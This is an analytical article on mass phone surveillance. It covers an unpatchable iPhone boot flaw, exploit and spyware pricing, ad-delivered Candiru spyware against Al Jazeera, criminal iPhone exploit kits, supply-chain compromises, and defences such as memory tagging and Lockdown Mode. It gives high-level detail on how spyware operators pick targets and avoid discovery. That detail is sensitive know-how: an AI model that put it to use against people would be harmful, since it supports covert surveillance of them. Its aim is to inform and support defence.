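Encryption still makes mass surveillance much harder. Hackers who break into a phone company's network, as in the Salt Typhoon campaign, could collect many customers' ordinary text messages from a single point. If those customers use encrypted apps, the hackers need access to a device or unprotected backup belonging to someone in each conversation.

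### usbliter8, a flaw that Apple cannot repair

When an iPhone starts, each piece of software checks the signature of the next before running it. No earlier software can check the first piece, SecureROM, so Apple builds it permanently into the chip. This protects SecureROM from tampering but also prevents Apple from fixing a mistake in it after the phone leaves the factory.

On 18 June 2026, the security firm Paradigm Shift published an exploit for such a mistake, called usbliter8 (Paganini, 2026, *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices*). The affected phones include the iPhone XR, XS and 11 (9to5Mac, *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*). An attacker can use the exploit to take over the phone's start-up process and load altered system software.

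To use the exploit, an attacker must have the phone in hand and connect special hardware to it, so a hacker in another country could not use it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* therefore says the added risk is to phones that are seized, stolen or left unattended. A border guard could use the exploit on a traveller's phone, for example.

Encrypted data on the phone should remain secure even if the attacker has the phone in hand, because the exploit does not directly affect the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects the passcode and encryption keys. But Paradigm Shift warns that the exploit gives attackers more ways to target it.

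The flaw is permanent, but the attacker loses control of the phone when it restarts. VPNCentral's *Unpatchable usbliter8 Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* classes the exploit as tethered, meaning the attacker has to reconnect the hardware after every restart, so usbliter8 by itself does not reach the top of the ladder. In principle, someone could hand a phone back with altered software still running and spy on its owner until the next restart.

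The only complete remedy is a newer phone, and that phone may also become vulnerable later. In 2019 researchers published a similar flaw, checkm8, in the iPhone X and earlier models. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) urged journalists, activists and politicians to move to phones with the A12 chip or later. Anyone who took that advice then and still has the same phone is now exposed to usbliter8. The method does not work on chips from the A14 onwards.

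Physical access is a realistic route for police, who can take people's phones when they detain them. Citizen Lab's list of past abuses in Serbia includes the use of Cellebrite's phone data extraction tools to plant spyware called NoviSpy. The SHARE Foundation found a new version of NoviSpy on two phones in 2026, according to EDRi's *14 students and opposition politicians targeted by spyware in Serbia*. Such spyware can read everything on the phone and secretly record its screen. This approach may not require an expensive remote exploit, but an officer has to get hold of each phone.

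### What exploits and spyware cost

Brokers buy exploits from researchers and sell them to governments, and some publish their maximum prices. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for the best phone exploits. Two competitors, Zerodium and Crowdfense, were then publicly offering at most $2.5 million and $3 million, according to SecurityWeek.

Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, raised the prices it pays for exploits in 2024. It offered up to $7 million for iPhone exploits, $5 million for Android and $8 million for WhatsApp and iMessage, according to Red Hot Cyber, which attributes the increase partly to demand and partly to better security. ForkLog listed the same iPhone and Android prices in 2026.

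These figures are advertised maximums, and brokers may pay less. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* reports that Crowdfense's whole budget for the 2024 programme was $30 million, enough to buy only four iPhone chains at the top price. Even so, brokers offer far more than the companies whose products they target. According to ForkLog, Google's record reward for reporting flaws is $605,000, paid in 2022 for a chain of five Android bugs. Crowdfense's top price for Android is about eight times as much.

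A government can license spyware instead of buying exploits directly. A leaked Candiru proposal, public since at least 2021, offered unlimited infection attempts for €16 million, but the customer could monitor only ten devices at once. According to Recorded Future, the customer could pay another €1.5 million to monitor 15 more devices and operate in one more country, and a separate €1.5 million for direct control of the infected devices. An operator could use that control to plant incriminating files.

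Candiru's basic package comes to €1.6 million for each device monitored at once, and the first extension to €100,000 for each additional device. A customer could spy on more than ten people in a year by switching targets. At the lower rate, monitoring a thousand devices at once would cost about €100 million. These are Candiru's prices, and its own cost of infecting one more device may have been far lower. An attacker with its own exploits and spyware would not have to pay for a licence.

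## From one phone to millions

Candiru's price list limited its customers to a small number of devices at a time, but its spyware was also used in an operation that showed adverts to people around the world. That operation is a useful test of reach because investigators have evidence of how many devices it contacted and how many it infected.

### How the Discover-Tech adverts worked

Discover-Tech, an Israeli company registered in March 2020, presented itself as an ordinary buyer of advertising space. *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google and the industry group IAB Europe listed the company as an approved vendor for almost six years. Citizen Lab found no evidence that the company did any legitimate advertising. Discover-Tech gave spyware firms, including Candiru, access to a platform called Controlium, where they could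 select a target by advertising ID, browser identifier or internet address.

An online advert can contain code as well as a picture, and the code runs when the advert appears. EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) outlines what happened next:

1. Code in the advert contacted Discover-Tech's server.
2. The server apparently used the device's internet address and advertising ID to decide whether its owner was a target.
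3. Most people were not targets, and the server sent their devices no further code to run.
4. A target's device went on to contact a Candiru server, which checked the device before the infection went ahead.

Malicious adverts and zero-click attacks both existed already. Budington and Klosowski (2026) explain in *Lessons Learned From 'AdFection' and What To Do Next* that the novelty was in combining the two and using the advertising industry's own data to pick out the victims.

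Discover-Tech bid on 3.77 billion impressions (single showings of an advert) across almost 200,000 apps and websites between March and June 2026, according to bidding records it left on a server where anyone could read them. It will have lost many of those auctions. Confiant, an advertising security firm that ran a parallel investigation, estimated that Discover-Tech showed at least 10 million adverts a day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation, researchers say* (2026). That would come to about 1.2 billion over four months, with many people seeing more than one. Confiant could tie only a tiny fraction of the adverts to Candiru.

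The adverts directed millions of devices to contact Candiru's servers. Smalley reported that Citizen Lab thinks this was "likely for large-scale tracking and reconnaissance". That purpose is an inference, but Citizen Lab has firmer evidence for the attack on Al Jazeera, including the broadcaster's network logs and a spyware file from one of its devices.

### Which devices the spyware infected

At least 45 Al Jazeera devices were infected in 2024 and 2025, according to a CBC News report quoted in *How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware* (Heer, 2026). EconoTimes describes the 45 as targets, not confirmed infections, but Rijo and Smalley also write of infections.

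*Der Trojaner kam per Online-Werbung* (Meineck and Dachwitz, 2026) reports that the devices were apparently Windows computers. The spyware file that researchers recovered was a Windows file, and *Israel Was Inside Al Jazeera's Computers* (Eldin, 2026), a commentary by a former staff member, also refers to 45 computers. An earlier attack through hacked websites, which WeLiveSecurity (2021) linked to Candiru, went ahead only if the visitor was using Windows or a Mac.

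The Al Jazeera case is therefore weak evidence that an advert can take over a phone, but much better evidence that advertisers can find and track phones. Discover-Tech's adverts ran in Android and iPhone apps, its customers could pick out a phone by its advertising ID, and it sometimes tried to extract the owner's phone number. To break into a phone, an attacker would still need an exploit chain that worked on that model and software version. Such chains have worked against Al Jazeera before. Citizen Lab found that in July and August 2020, government operatives used Pegasus to hack 36 personal phones belonging to Al Jazeera staff, apparently through a zero-click flaw in iMessage.

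### Why millions of contacts led to dozens of known infections

Dividing 45 by the millions of devices contacted would not give a true infection rate, because the infections date from 2024 and 2025, the bidding records date from 2026, and there are probably victims nobody has found. The adverts appeared on networks at NATO, the US Department of Defense and the International Criminal Court, among others, and Smalley notes that it is unknown how many officials' devices were infected. Meineck and Dachwitz add that technical traces suggest Saudi Arabia's foreign ministry was another target.

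But undercounting is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If two million devices contacted Candiru's servers and the true number of infections was a hundred times the known figure, the spyware would still have infected only 4,500 of them, or less than a quarter of one per cent.

Most of the gap was deliberate. The operators wanted particular people, and sending the attack code to anyone else would have given more researchers a chance to capture it. So we can't infer from this case how many devices they could have infected if they had tried to infect everyone. The case does show that profiling is easier to scale than infection. Discover-Tech could profile another million people just by buying more adverts, and it lost little if someone noticed one, whereas infecting another million would have exposed the attack code, which was the most valuable thing its customers had.

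Even this selective operation was discovered. Al Jazeera's security team noticed the intrusion, according to Eldin, and gave its logs to Citizen Lab. The logs repeatedly showed contact with Discover-Tech, then with the Candiru server that checked devices, then with the server that controlled the spyware. But Google and IAB Europe did not remove the company from their lists until October 2026, at least nine months after the last infection dated to 2025.

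### Coruna and DarkSword in criminal hands

Criminals, by contrast, use leaked iPhone exploits against almost anyone. Two exploit kits, Coruna and DarkSword, include code that checks the visiting phone and picks an attack to suit it. Coruna, which criminals were already using in 2025, contains five exploit chains for iOS versions 13.0 to 17.2.1. DarkSword covers versions 18.4 to 18.7 and uses six flaws, all of which Apple had fixed by iOS 26.3.

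*MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes a criminal operation that distributes these kits through adverts. Someone who taps one of the adverts on a vulnerable iPhone loses control of the phone while the page loads, without downloading anything. Between 12 May and 17 November 2026, Confiant linked more than 480 web domains to the operation, which targeted people in over 47 countries. The kits can copy messages, photos, saved passwords and the recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets. The operators use a system that credits each stolen wallet to the advertising campaign that brought in the victim.

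Spies have used old exploits in a similar way. In November 2026 the French security company Sekoia described a campaign it attributed to APT29, a hacking group linked to Russia. The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) reports that the attackers planted code on legitimate websites, including those of a US chemical industry association and a far-right European political party. They also built imitation websites and tampered with a visitor-counting script that other sites load, made by the Ukrainian company Plerdy.

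The APT29 campaign relied on already-patched flaws (n-days), so it worked only on phones that had missed updates. It could copy nearly everything from iPhones running iOS 18.5, including WhatsApp and Telegram databases, photos and health data. It took only browser cookies from iPhones running iOS 16.7, and Chrome data and Wi-Fi passwords from Android phones.

Sekoia could not tell whether the attackers were targeting visitors to particular websites or trying to break into as many phones as possible, copying everyone's data and looking for interesting people afterwards. Several of the sites were likely to attract people of military or political interest, which suggests targeting. But mass attacks are no longer reckless when attackers use n-days, which exploit flaws the maker already knows about, because they aren't risking a secret exploit.

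### Apple's statement a year later

Apple stated in 2025 that no widespread malware attack on iPhones had ever succeeded, and that the only system-level attacks it saw came from mercenary spyware. The second claim no longer holds. Greig (2026) reports in *Website management platform Optimizely confirms hackers put malicious code into customer sites* that about 75 per cent of the security firm iVerify's detections involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword. This figure covers only one company's detections, so it doesn't measure the share of all iPhones that are infected.

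The first claim is harder to judge. In late November 2026 Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, wrote that iPhone users were "being hacked on a massive scale". Days later WhatsApp announced that it would require everyone on a vulnerable version of iOS to update, and would log out anyone whose phone showed signs of being hacked, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026). A company with billions of users would be unlikely to do this for a handful of victims.

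But neither WhatsApp nor Telegram said how many infections there were. The published estimate for Coruna is in the thousands, and it predates much of the 2026 activity. With more than a billion iPhones in use, even 100,000 infections would amount to fewer than one iPhone in ten thousand. Criminals now aim iPhone attacks at ordinary people in dozens of countries, but nobody has shown that the attacks have succeeded against more than a very small share of those people.

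The economics of phone hacking have changed more than the number of infected phones. Once an exploit chain leaks, someone else has already paid the millions of dollars it cost, so a thief can profit from victims who would not have been worth that price.

### What gets harder as the numbers grow

An attacker targeting a whole population, rather than one person, needs exploits for every common combination of phone model and software. Neither Coruna nor DarkSword works on iPhones running iOS 17.3 to 18.3 or the newest software. MoldyRoost's code mentions two more kits, SilkPath and GhostWave, that seem meant to fill these gaps, but important files were missing from the copy Confiant found, so it is unclear how well they work. Android phones come from many manufacturers, each with its own hardware and changes to the software, so an exploit chain that takes full control of one model may fail on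 another.

**Unreliable exploits.** Many exploits work by corrupting a phone's memory in a precise way, and an attempt that goes slightly wrong can crash the app. Memory tagging, the defence Apple built into the iPhone 17, crashes an app that tries to use memory with the wrong tag, and leaves a record. An exploit that works 95 per cent of the time would fail about twice on 45 devices, and the owners would probably think nothing of it. On a million devices it would fail 50,000 times, and the maker could receive thousands of similar crash reports from people with nothing else in common.

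Spyware has to send what it collects somewhere, and that traffic can be detected. An hour of compressed speech takes up roughly 10 megabytes, so recording a million phones for 16 hours a day would produce about 160 terabytes daily. The 160 megabytes from each phone might pass for video or a photo backup, but the servers that receive the total are more conspicuous. Once an investigator has identified one of them, any organisation that keeps network logs can search for past contact with it. The attacker can reduce the traffic by searching for keywords on the phone and sending only the matches, but will then miss relevant conversations that don't contain those keywords.

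**Losing the exploit.** Heavy use of a zero-day raises the risk that someone will discover and patch it. Criminals using n-days have less to protect because those flaws are already known. If someone exposes one of their web domains, they can register another, as MoldyRoost's use of more than 480 domains suggests. They do lose potential victims over time as people update or replace their phones.

### The chance of staying hidden

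The earlier formula for staying hidden also applies to uses of an exploit. If each use has a chance *d* of leading to discovery, the chance that the exploit is still secret after *n* uses is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for four invented values of *d*.

| Chance of discovery per use | After 1,000 uses | After 100,000 uses | After 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
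| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99.9% | 90% |

To have an even chance of infecting 50 million phones in secret, an attacker would need *d* to be about one in 72 million.

Attackers can lower *d* by choosing their victims. Discover-Tech's server and Candiru's device check both kept attack code away from people who were not targets, some of whom would have been security researchers. But an attacker who targets everyone must also target those researchers and the staff of Apple, Google and every intelligence agency. The average *d* may therefore be higher for a whole population than for a chosen list, although famous targets such as Al Jazeera also have experts watching their networks.

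The model leaves out the time between discovery and response. On average, the first discovery comes after 1/*d* uses. If the attacker infects *r* phones a day and defenders need *T* days to stop the attack, the expected total is about 1/*d* + *rT*. If *d* is one in 10,000, an attacker who infects 100 phones a day would be discovered after about 100 days on average, and would have infected about 13,000 phones if the response took another 30 days. An attacker who could infect a million phones an hour would be discovered within a minute on average, but would have infected about 16 million phones if defenders needed 16 hours to respond.

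An attack on a population could therefore succeed without staying secret if it were fast enough. The attacker would need a way to reach millions of devices within hours.

### One break-in that reaches many

Millions of devices depend on the same few companies for updates, apps, storage and parts of web pages, so an attacker who breaks into one of these companies may not have to target each victim separately.

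#### Web scripts

Many websites load small programs, called scripts, from other companies. Optimizely supplies one that lets website owners test different versions of a page. On 16 November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in Optimizely's service to add malicious code to the scripts of at least 178 organisations, including CNN, the BBC and Zoom, according to The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026). The code tried to steal card details and divert cryptocurrency payments. On iPhones and iPads, it was also set up to deliver Coruna and DarkSword.

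Report URI, a firm that monitors website scripts, first saw the code in the BBC's script at 04:21 UTC. A mass clean-up began at about 20:40, a little over 16 hours later, and by 21:52 only one organisation's script still contained the code. Another security firm, Cynet, had independently noticed browsers connecting to the attacker's server. An attack on so many large websites was hard to miss, but many visitors could have loaded the code before the clean-up began.

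The known proceeds were small. Report URI traced at least $7,000 in stolen cryptocurrency but could not count the stolen card numbers or infected iPhones. The attackers could reach people through the shared script, but they still needed a way into the phones. Code in a web page is confined to the browser unless an exploit chain gets it out, and these kits were built mainly for iPhones that had missed updates. Stealing a card number was much easier and worked even on an updated phone, because the visitor typed it into the page where the malicious code was already running.

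A quieter attack can last longer. APT29 tampered with Plerdy's script from 27 August to 3 September 2026, and Sekoia discovered the campaign only in mid-October. Some criminals have managed similar attacks without breaking in. They bought expired web addresses from which websites were still loading old advertising or analytics code, and used them to send visitors to the exploit kits.

#### Software updates

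A hijacked update can do more than a hijacked web script, because devices treat updates as trusted software and install them with wide powers. In the best-known case, in 2020, hackers hid a backdoor in updates from SolarWinds, a US company whose software many large organisations use to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers installed the updates. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, which security researchers associate with the hacking group APT29.

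As with Discover-Tech, the hackers had access to many targets but used it on few, going further into only about 100 companies and nine US government agencies. That restraint helped them stay hidden for most of a year. They were discovered when the security firm FireEye investigated a suspicious device registered to an employee's account and found that the hackers had broken into its own systems.

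In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, caught another attack sooner, by luck. He noticed that logging in to some computers took about half a second longer than usual, and traced the delay to a hidden way in that someone had added to XZ Utils, a free compression tool found in most versions of the Linux operating system. The altered tool had reached some test versions of Linux but not most of the servers that would eventually have installed it.

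#### App stores and factories

In 2015, app developers in China unknowingly built iPhone apps with a doctored copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps. The doctored copy added code called XcodeGhost to apps that then passed Apple's review. About 128 million people had downloaded the affected apps, according to Apple emails that emerged in a 2021 court case.

XcodeGhost came closer than any other known attack to reaching a whole population of iPhones, and it is hard to reconcile with Apple's claim about widespread malware. But the sandbox limited the code to what each infected app could already do. It collected details such as the phone's name and type, much less than Pegasus can take. Apple said it had no evidence that anyone had used the code to do harm.

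Some devices are compromised before their owners buy them. In July 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a network of more than 10 million hijacked Android devices, mainly cheap TV boxes and similar products that Google had not certified. Many came with the malware installed. The operators used the devices mostly for advertising fraud, but the case shows that an attacker can control millions of devices at once when their makers have weak security or are complicit.

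#### Cloud providers and phone makers

An attacker who breaks into a cloud provider can get many people's photos, emails and backups without touching their phones. The Salt Typhoon hackers got call records in a similar way, through phone companies. But this kind of break-in does not give the attacker control of the phones.

The update systems of Apple and the large Android manufacturers would be worth more to a spy than any of these. iPhones install system software that Apple has signed, so someone who controlled the signing process could put spyware on a very large share of them without an exploit chain. Differences between models and versions would not be an obstacle, because Apple already builds its updates to fit them. The attacker would have to get past the security of one of the world's richest companies, probably with help from inside it.

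Spyware in an update for everyone would still be hard to keep secret, because the researchers most likely to recognise it routinely take new versions of iOS apart to see what has changed. The spyware might do its damage before they finished, though. An altered update sent to only a few hundred chosen phones would be much harder to find.

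## What present security practice stops and what it leaves open

An attacker who cannot break into a shared supplier has to get past the defences on each phone. Some defences come with every phone, while others need recent hardware or a little-known setting.

### Adverts, apps and compartments

An attack through an advert fails if the phone never loads the advert. Ad blockers check each address a page tries to contact against a list of known advertising companies and block any matches. In 2022 the FBI advised people to use an ad blocker when searching the web, because criminals were buying adverts that imitated real businesses.

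An ad blocker in a browser generally doesn't block adverts inside other apps, where many of Discover-Tech's adverts ran. It may not help with a hacked website either, since the hostile code can come from the site itself. Surveys tend to find that roughly three in ten internet users say they use an ad blocker on some device, but there is no good count for phones.

If the attacker offers an app instead, it may have to pass a review. Apple's reviewers let eleven versions of the spyware app MySupport into the App Store. Google's Play Protect scans apps on Android phones, including apps from outside Google's store. According to the Android Open Source Project (2026), it is on by default on devices that come with Google's services. Most phones sold in China don't have those services, and neither do cheap TV boxes like the ones in the BadBox network. Scanning probably works best against apps that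 many people install, because Google has few copies to examine when spyware is made for a dozen targets.

Every iPhone and modern Android phone confines running apps to a sandbox. But the sandbox does not restrict anything the owner has allowed, and attackers often escape it by corrupting the phone's memory.

### How memory tagging stops an attack

A running program stores its data in pieces of memory, which it requests from the system and later gives back. Many programs use older languages that do not check whether the program stays inside its own pieces. Attackers exploit two common mistakes:

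- **Buffer overflow.** The program writes more data than a piece can hold. Suppose a messaging app sets aside 64 bytes for a sender's name, and a hostile message contains a name of 80 bytes. The last 16 bytes overwrite whatever is next door, which could be data that controls what the app does next.
- **Use after free.** The program gives a piece back but keeps its old address. The system reuses the piece, and the attacker arranges for it to hold hostile data. The program then returns to the old address and treats that data as its own.

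Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, introduced with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in 2025, is designed to catch both mistakes. The system gives each small piece of memory a secret tag, and a program must present the same tag whenever it reads or changes that piece. If the tags differ, the processor blocks the access, and the system can stop the program.

In the overflow example, neighbouring pieces have different tags, so the processor blocks the 65th byte. In the second case, the system changes the tag when it reuses the piece. The program's old address still carries the old tag, so the processor blocks that access too.

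Tags slow the phone down, so Apple uses them only where faster protection is too coarse. The system already stores different types of data in separate areas, which makes it hard for an attacker to replace, say, part of a picture with a list of permissions. But those areas come in blocks of 16 kilobytes, so tags are used to protect the smaller pieces inside them.

The protection fails if an attacker can learn the tags. Processors save time by starting work before they know whether they will need it, and tiny differences in the timing of that work can reveal secrets. Apple says it designed its chips so that tags do not affect this early work, and that it often changes the starting point of the random number generator that picks the tags.

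An attacker could also guess the tag. The Arm standard that Apple built on has only 16 possible tags, so a guess has about a one-in-16 chance of being right. If an exploit needed one correct guess, an attacker who tried it on a million phones would get past the tag on about 62,500 and crash a program on the rest.

### Apple's test of its own protection

Apple's own team of attackers worked on the system from 2020 to 2025. They took exploit chains that had worked against real iPhones and tried to rebuild them on phones with the new protection. They also tried recent flaws that seemed most likely to still work against it.

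The team could not rebuild any of the old chains. Attackers can usually repair a broken chain by replacing the fixed flaw with another, but here so many steps failed that new flaws did not help. Apple published a chart showing which steps the protection blocked in six of these chains. Apple concedes that the protection misses some mistakes, such as an overflow that stays within a single piece of memory and so never reaches memory with a different tag. It calls these mistakes extremely rare.

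This is good evidence that old methods stopped working, but Apple tested its own product, and its team could report only on attacks it thought of. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reported that researchers using AI have since got past the protection and that Apple responded with an update. Memory tagging also doesn't stop attacks that leave memory intact, such as MySupport's requests for permission.

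The protection is incomplete even on a new iPhone. It covers the kernel and more than 70 of Apple's own system processes, but other companies have to adopt it for their apps. This matters because attackers often get into phones through messaging apps.

Older iPhones can sort data by type but lack the hardware for tags. Apple has not said how many iPhones have that hardware. If people keep an iPhone for five years on average, they replace about a fifth of all iPhones each year. At that rate, no more than about a quarter of iPhones would have the hardware by December 2026, fifteen months after the iPhone 17 went on sale.

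### Memory tagging on Android

Google's Pixel phones have had tagging hardware since the Pixel 8 in 2023, two years before the iPhone, but Google did not turn it on for everyone. Owners of supported phones can turn it on through Advanced Protection, a setting Google introduced with Android 16 in 2025. The setting also blocks apps from unknown sources, stops the phone from using insecure 2G networks and restarts the phone if it stays locked for three days.

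Apple argues that tagging is less effective on Android because Google has not built it as deeply into the operating system. Apple is a competitor, but it can cite published research. Two teams showed that the timing of a Pixel's processor could reveal its tags, which let them bypass the protection in Chrome and in the kernel.

Few people could have used Advanced Protection in its first months. Only 7.5 per cent of Android devices ran Android 16 in December 2025, according to PhoneArena, and many of those phones lacked tagging hardware.

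### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode makes an iPhone, iPad or Mac harder to attack by switching off features that spyware often exploits. Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode* lists the main changes:

- Messages blocks most attachments other than images, and does not show link previews.
- The browser stops using certain complex technologies, including one that speeds up web pages by turning their code into machine instructions as they run.
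- FaceTime blocks calls from people the owner has never contacted.
- A locked device refuses wired connections to computers and accessories.
- Nobody can install a configuration profile, a file that changes many settings at once.

In March 2026 Apple said it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device using Lockdown Mode. MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) reported that Amnesty's Donncha Ó Cearbhaill had seen no evidence of one either. The headline is stronger than Apple's statement, which doesn't rule out undetected attacks. Investigators examine few phones, and a successful attack may leave no trace.

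There is also direct evidence that Lockdown Mode works. Citizen Lab has confirmed at least two cases in which it blocked a spyware attack, one by Pegasus and one by Predator. Google's researchers found spyware that stopped its attack if it detected Lockdown Mode, apparently because its makers would rather lose a target than leave traces. The record so far concerns real spyware, but *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) describes a November 2026 demonstration in which security researchers showed that a break-in is possible.

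Apple recommends the setting only for people who think they may face this kind of attack, and it does not publish how many use it. If everyone switched it on, people could no longer send each other most documents through Messages, and some websites would stop working properly.

### How long fixes take to arrive

Updates do more than any other defence to stop attacks that use known flaws, but a fix helps only after the phone installs it.

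Apple makes both the iPhone and its operating system, so it can release a fix for every supported model on the same day. But many phones don't install it immediately, even with automatic updates turned on. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told a customer in 2022 that automatic installation begins one to four weeks after release, which gives Apple time to find problems.

Apple sometimes publishes how many iPhones run its latest system, counting those that used the App Store on a particular day. *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (9to5Mac, 2026) and *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (MacRumors, 2026) report two such counts. *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci* (Vaculík, 2026) uses figures for iOS 27 from the analytics company TelemetryDeck, which are not strictly comparable with Apple's.

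| Software | Date | Share of phones or devices | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 26, after 150 days | 12 February 2026 | 66% of iPhones | 9to5Mac |
| iOS 26 | 7 June 2026 | 79% of iPhones | MacRumors |
| iOS 27 | Early November 2026 | About 36% of iPhones | Vaculík |
| iOS 27 | 3 December 2026 | 61% of iPhones | Vaculík |
| Android 8 to 12 | December 2025 | About 40% of Android devices | PhoneArena |

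These shares are only a rough guide to how many iPhones have a particular fix. Apple also fixes flaws in older systems, so an iPhone on iOS 26 may be fully patched. An iPhone on iOS 27 may have missed the latest update, and the TelemetryDeck figures would not show that.

About 7 per cent of iPhones were still on iOS 18 or earlier in December 2026. With more than a billion iPhones in use, that is over 70 million phones. Coruna and DarkSword were built to attack versions in this range, although some of these phones have fixes or run versions that neither kit covers. In March 2026 Apple began sending warnings to iPhones with vulnerable versions of iOS 13 to 17, according to heise online's *Apple*.

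#### Android's longer route

A fix for Android often has to pass through several organisations. Android's kernel is based on Linux, whose developers publish their fixes. Google adds each fix to its own version of the kernel, and the phone maker then builds it into an update for each model. During this time, anyone can read the fix and work out where the flaw is.

In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) measured how long fixes took to arrive for flaws they had shown to be exploitable on Android. Fixes that had reached Google's kernel branches had taken a median of 21.5 days, but counting the branches still waiting raised the median to at least 71 days. Fixes took a median of 181 days to reach the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. That figure comes from only eight cases and covers only the time until the update's release, so some owners will have waited longer. Google makes both phones, so it did not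 have to wait for another manufacturer.

Fixing flaws in a phone's chips takes another step. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024) found that Qualcomm and Samsung produce fixes, on average, within the 90 days that researchers customarily allow before publishing a flaw. Chip makers may have to test a fix on hundreds of phone models and get radio equipment certified again, whereas a browser maker supports only a few operating systems.

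The wait for a security update also depends on the phone's manufacturer and where its owner lives. Deng, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates*, analysed 567,000 update records for 904 devices from six manufacturers in 98 countries, and found notable differences between manufacturers, device types and regions. They also found that about 90 per cent of the vulnerabilities on unpatched devices were simple to exploit and needed no action from the user. Some of these flaws do not allow a remote zero-click attack on their own, because only an app already on the phone can exploit them.

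#### Phones that no longer get updates

More than 40 per cent of Android devices, or over a billion, no longer receive critical security updates, according to Google's figures in Jungco (2026), *Google Warns Over 1 Billion Android Phones Are Now at Risk*. They give an attacker with an old exploit many more potential targets than the iPhones that have missed updates.

Google can still repair parts of Android on some of these phones through its app store, without involving the phone maker. The Android Open Source Project states that devices with Android 10 or later may receive these updates. Android 10, 11 and 12 account for about 33 of the 40 percentage points in the table. But these updates do not replace the kernel, where a flaw can give an attacker control of the whole phone.

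An exploit for one phone model may fail on another, so a billion unpatched phones are not all easy targets. But someone whose phone no longer gets updates cannot fix its security flaws by being careful, and may not be able to afford a replacement. EU phone rules that took effect in June 2025, which are separate from those for home devices, aim to keep updates available for at least five years after a model is no longer sold.

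### What a restart removes

The Android malware in the APT29 campaign was not built to survive a restart, according to The Hacker News. But restarting a phone could not protect passwords the malware had already copied.

Since iOS 18.1, iPhones have restarted automatically after about three days without being unlocked. At least 93 per cent of iPhones have this feature, judging by the shares of iOS 26 and 27 in December 2026. The restart does little against remote spyware, because most people unlock their phones many times a day. It is more useful when police or thieves have the phone, since much of its data stays encrypted after a restart until someone enters the passcode.

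Some attacks also survive a restart. In October 2026, researchers demonstrated one on the iPhone 18 Pro, the first since iOS 9, according to WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026).

### Threat notifications

Apple warns people when it believes mercenary spyware has targeted them. The warning appears on the iPhone's lock screen, in its settings, in an email and on the person's Apple account page. Apple has sent these warnings to people in more than 150 countries since 2021.

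Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) reported that Apple sent an unusually large number of spyware warnings in August 2026, to customers in 110 countries. Apple sent another round to 99 countries at the end of October. *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Ragıp Soylu, a journalist in Turkey who had received his third warning that year. Apple does not say how many people it warns, so we can tell from the number of countries how widely spyware customers operate but not how many phones they attack.

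A spyware warning from Apple does not prove that an attack succeeded. Thailand's government made this point after several politicians received one, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Meets With Thai Officials Over iPhone Spyware Alerts [Report]*. Costin Raiu, a researcher who checked several notifications from the October round, had found no signs of compromise in the logs at that stage. Apple calls the warnings "high-confidence alerts", but will not explain what triggers them because spyware makers could use the explanation to avoid detection.

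The warnings often arrive too late to protect the person's data, but they can lead investigators to the spyware. The Serbian student learned about Pegasus from one of these warnings, and Citizen Lab then examined the phone. If investigators find the exploit, Apple can fix the flaw for everyone.

### Passkeys and stolen accounts

An attacker who cannot get into a phone may try its owner's online accounts instead. A passkey protects an account without a password that someone could steal:

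1. The phone creates two matching keys for a website. It keeps one secret and gives the website the other.
2. When the owner logs in, the website sends a random number.
3. The owner unlocks the phone, which signs the number with the secret key.
4. The website checks the signature with its own key.

A phone uses a passkey only at the web address it was created for, so a fake login page gets nothing useful. A thief who breaks into the website gets only the keys that check signatures, which cannot be used to log in.

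Passkeys do not prevent someone from copying the cookie that keeps a person logged in, which Candiru's Windows spyware could do. They also help less if the website still accepts a password or lets a caller talk the help desk into a reset. About 800 million Google accounts, a minority of the total, had used a passkey by late 2024.

### Why layers limit mass attacks more than targeted ones

An attack that gets past every defence on 5 per cent of phones would reach 2.5 million people in a country of 50 million phone owners. That would be plenty for a thief, who doesn't care which people they are, but a government that wanted to spy on everyone would miss the other 47.5 million.

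An attacker targeting one person can keep trying. If 20 different methods each have an independent 5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The attacker can also find out which phone the person uses, send a message that looks as if it came from a colleague, infect a laptop or wait for a border guard to take the phone. Spending several million dollars to target a head of state may be worthwhile, but spending even $100 on each of 50 million people would cost $5 billion.

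Someone could try all 20 methods on the whole population, but using each one that widely would make defenders much more likely to discover and block it.

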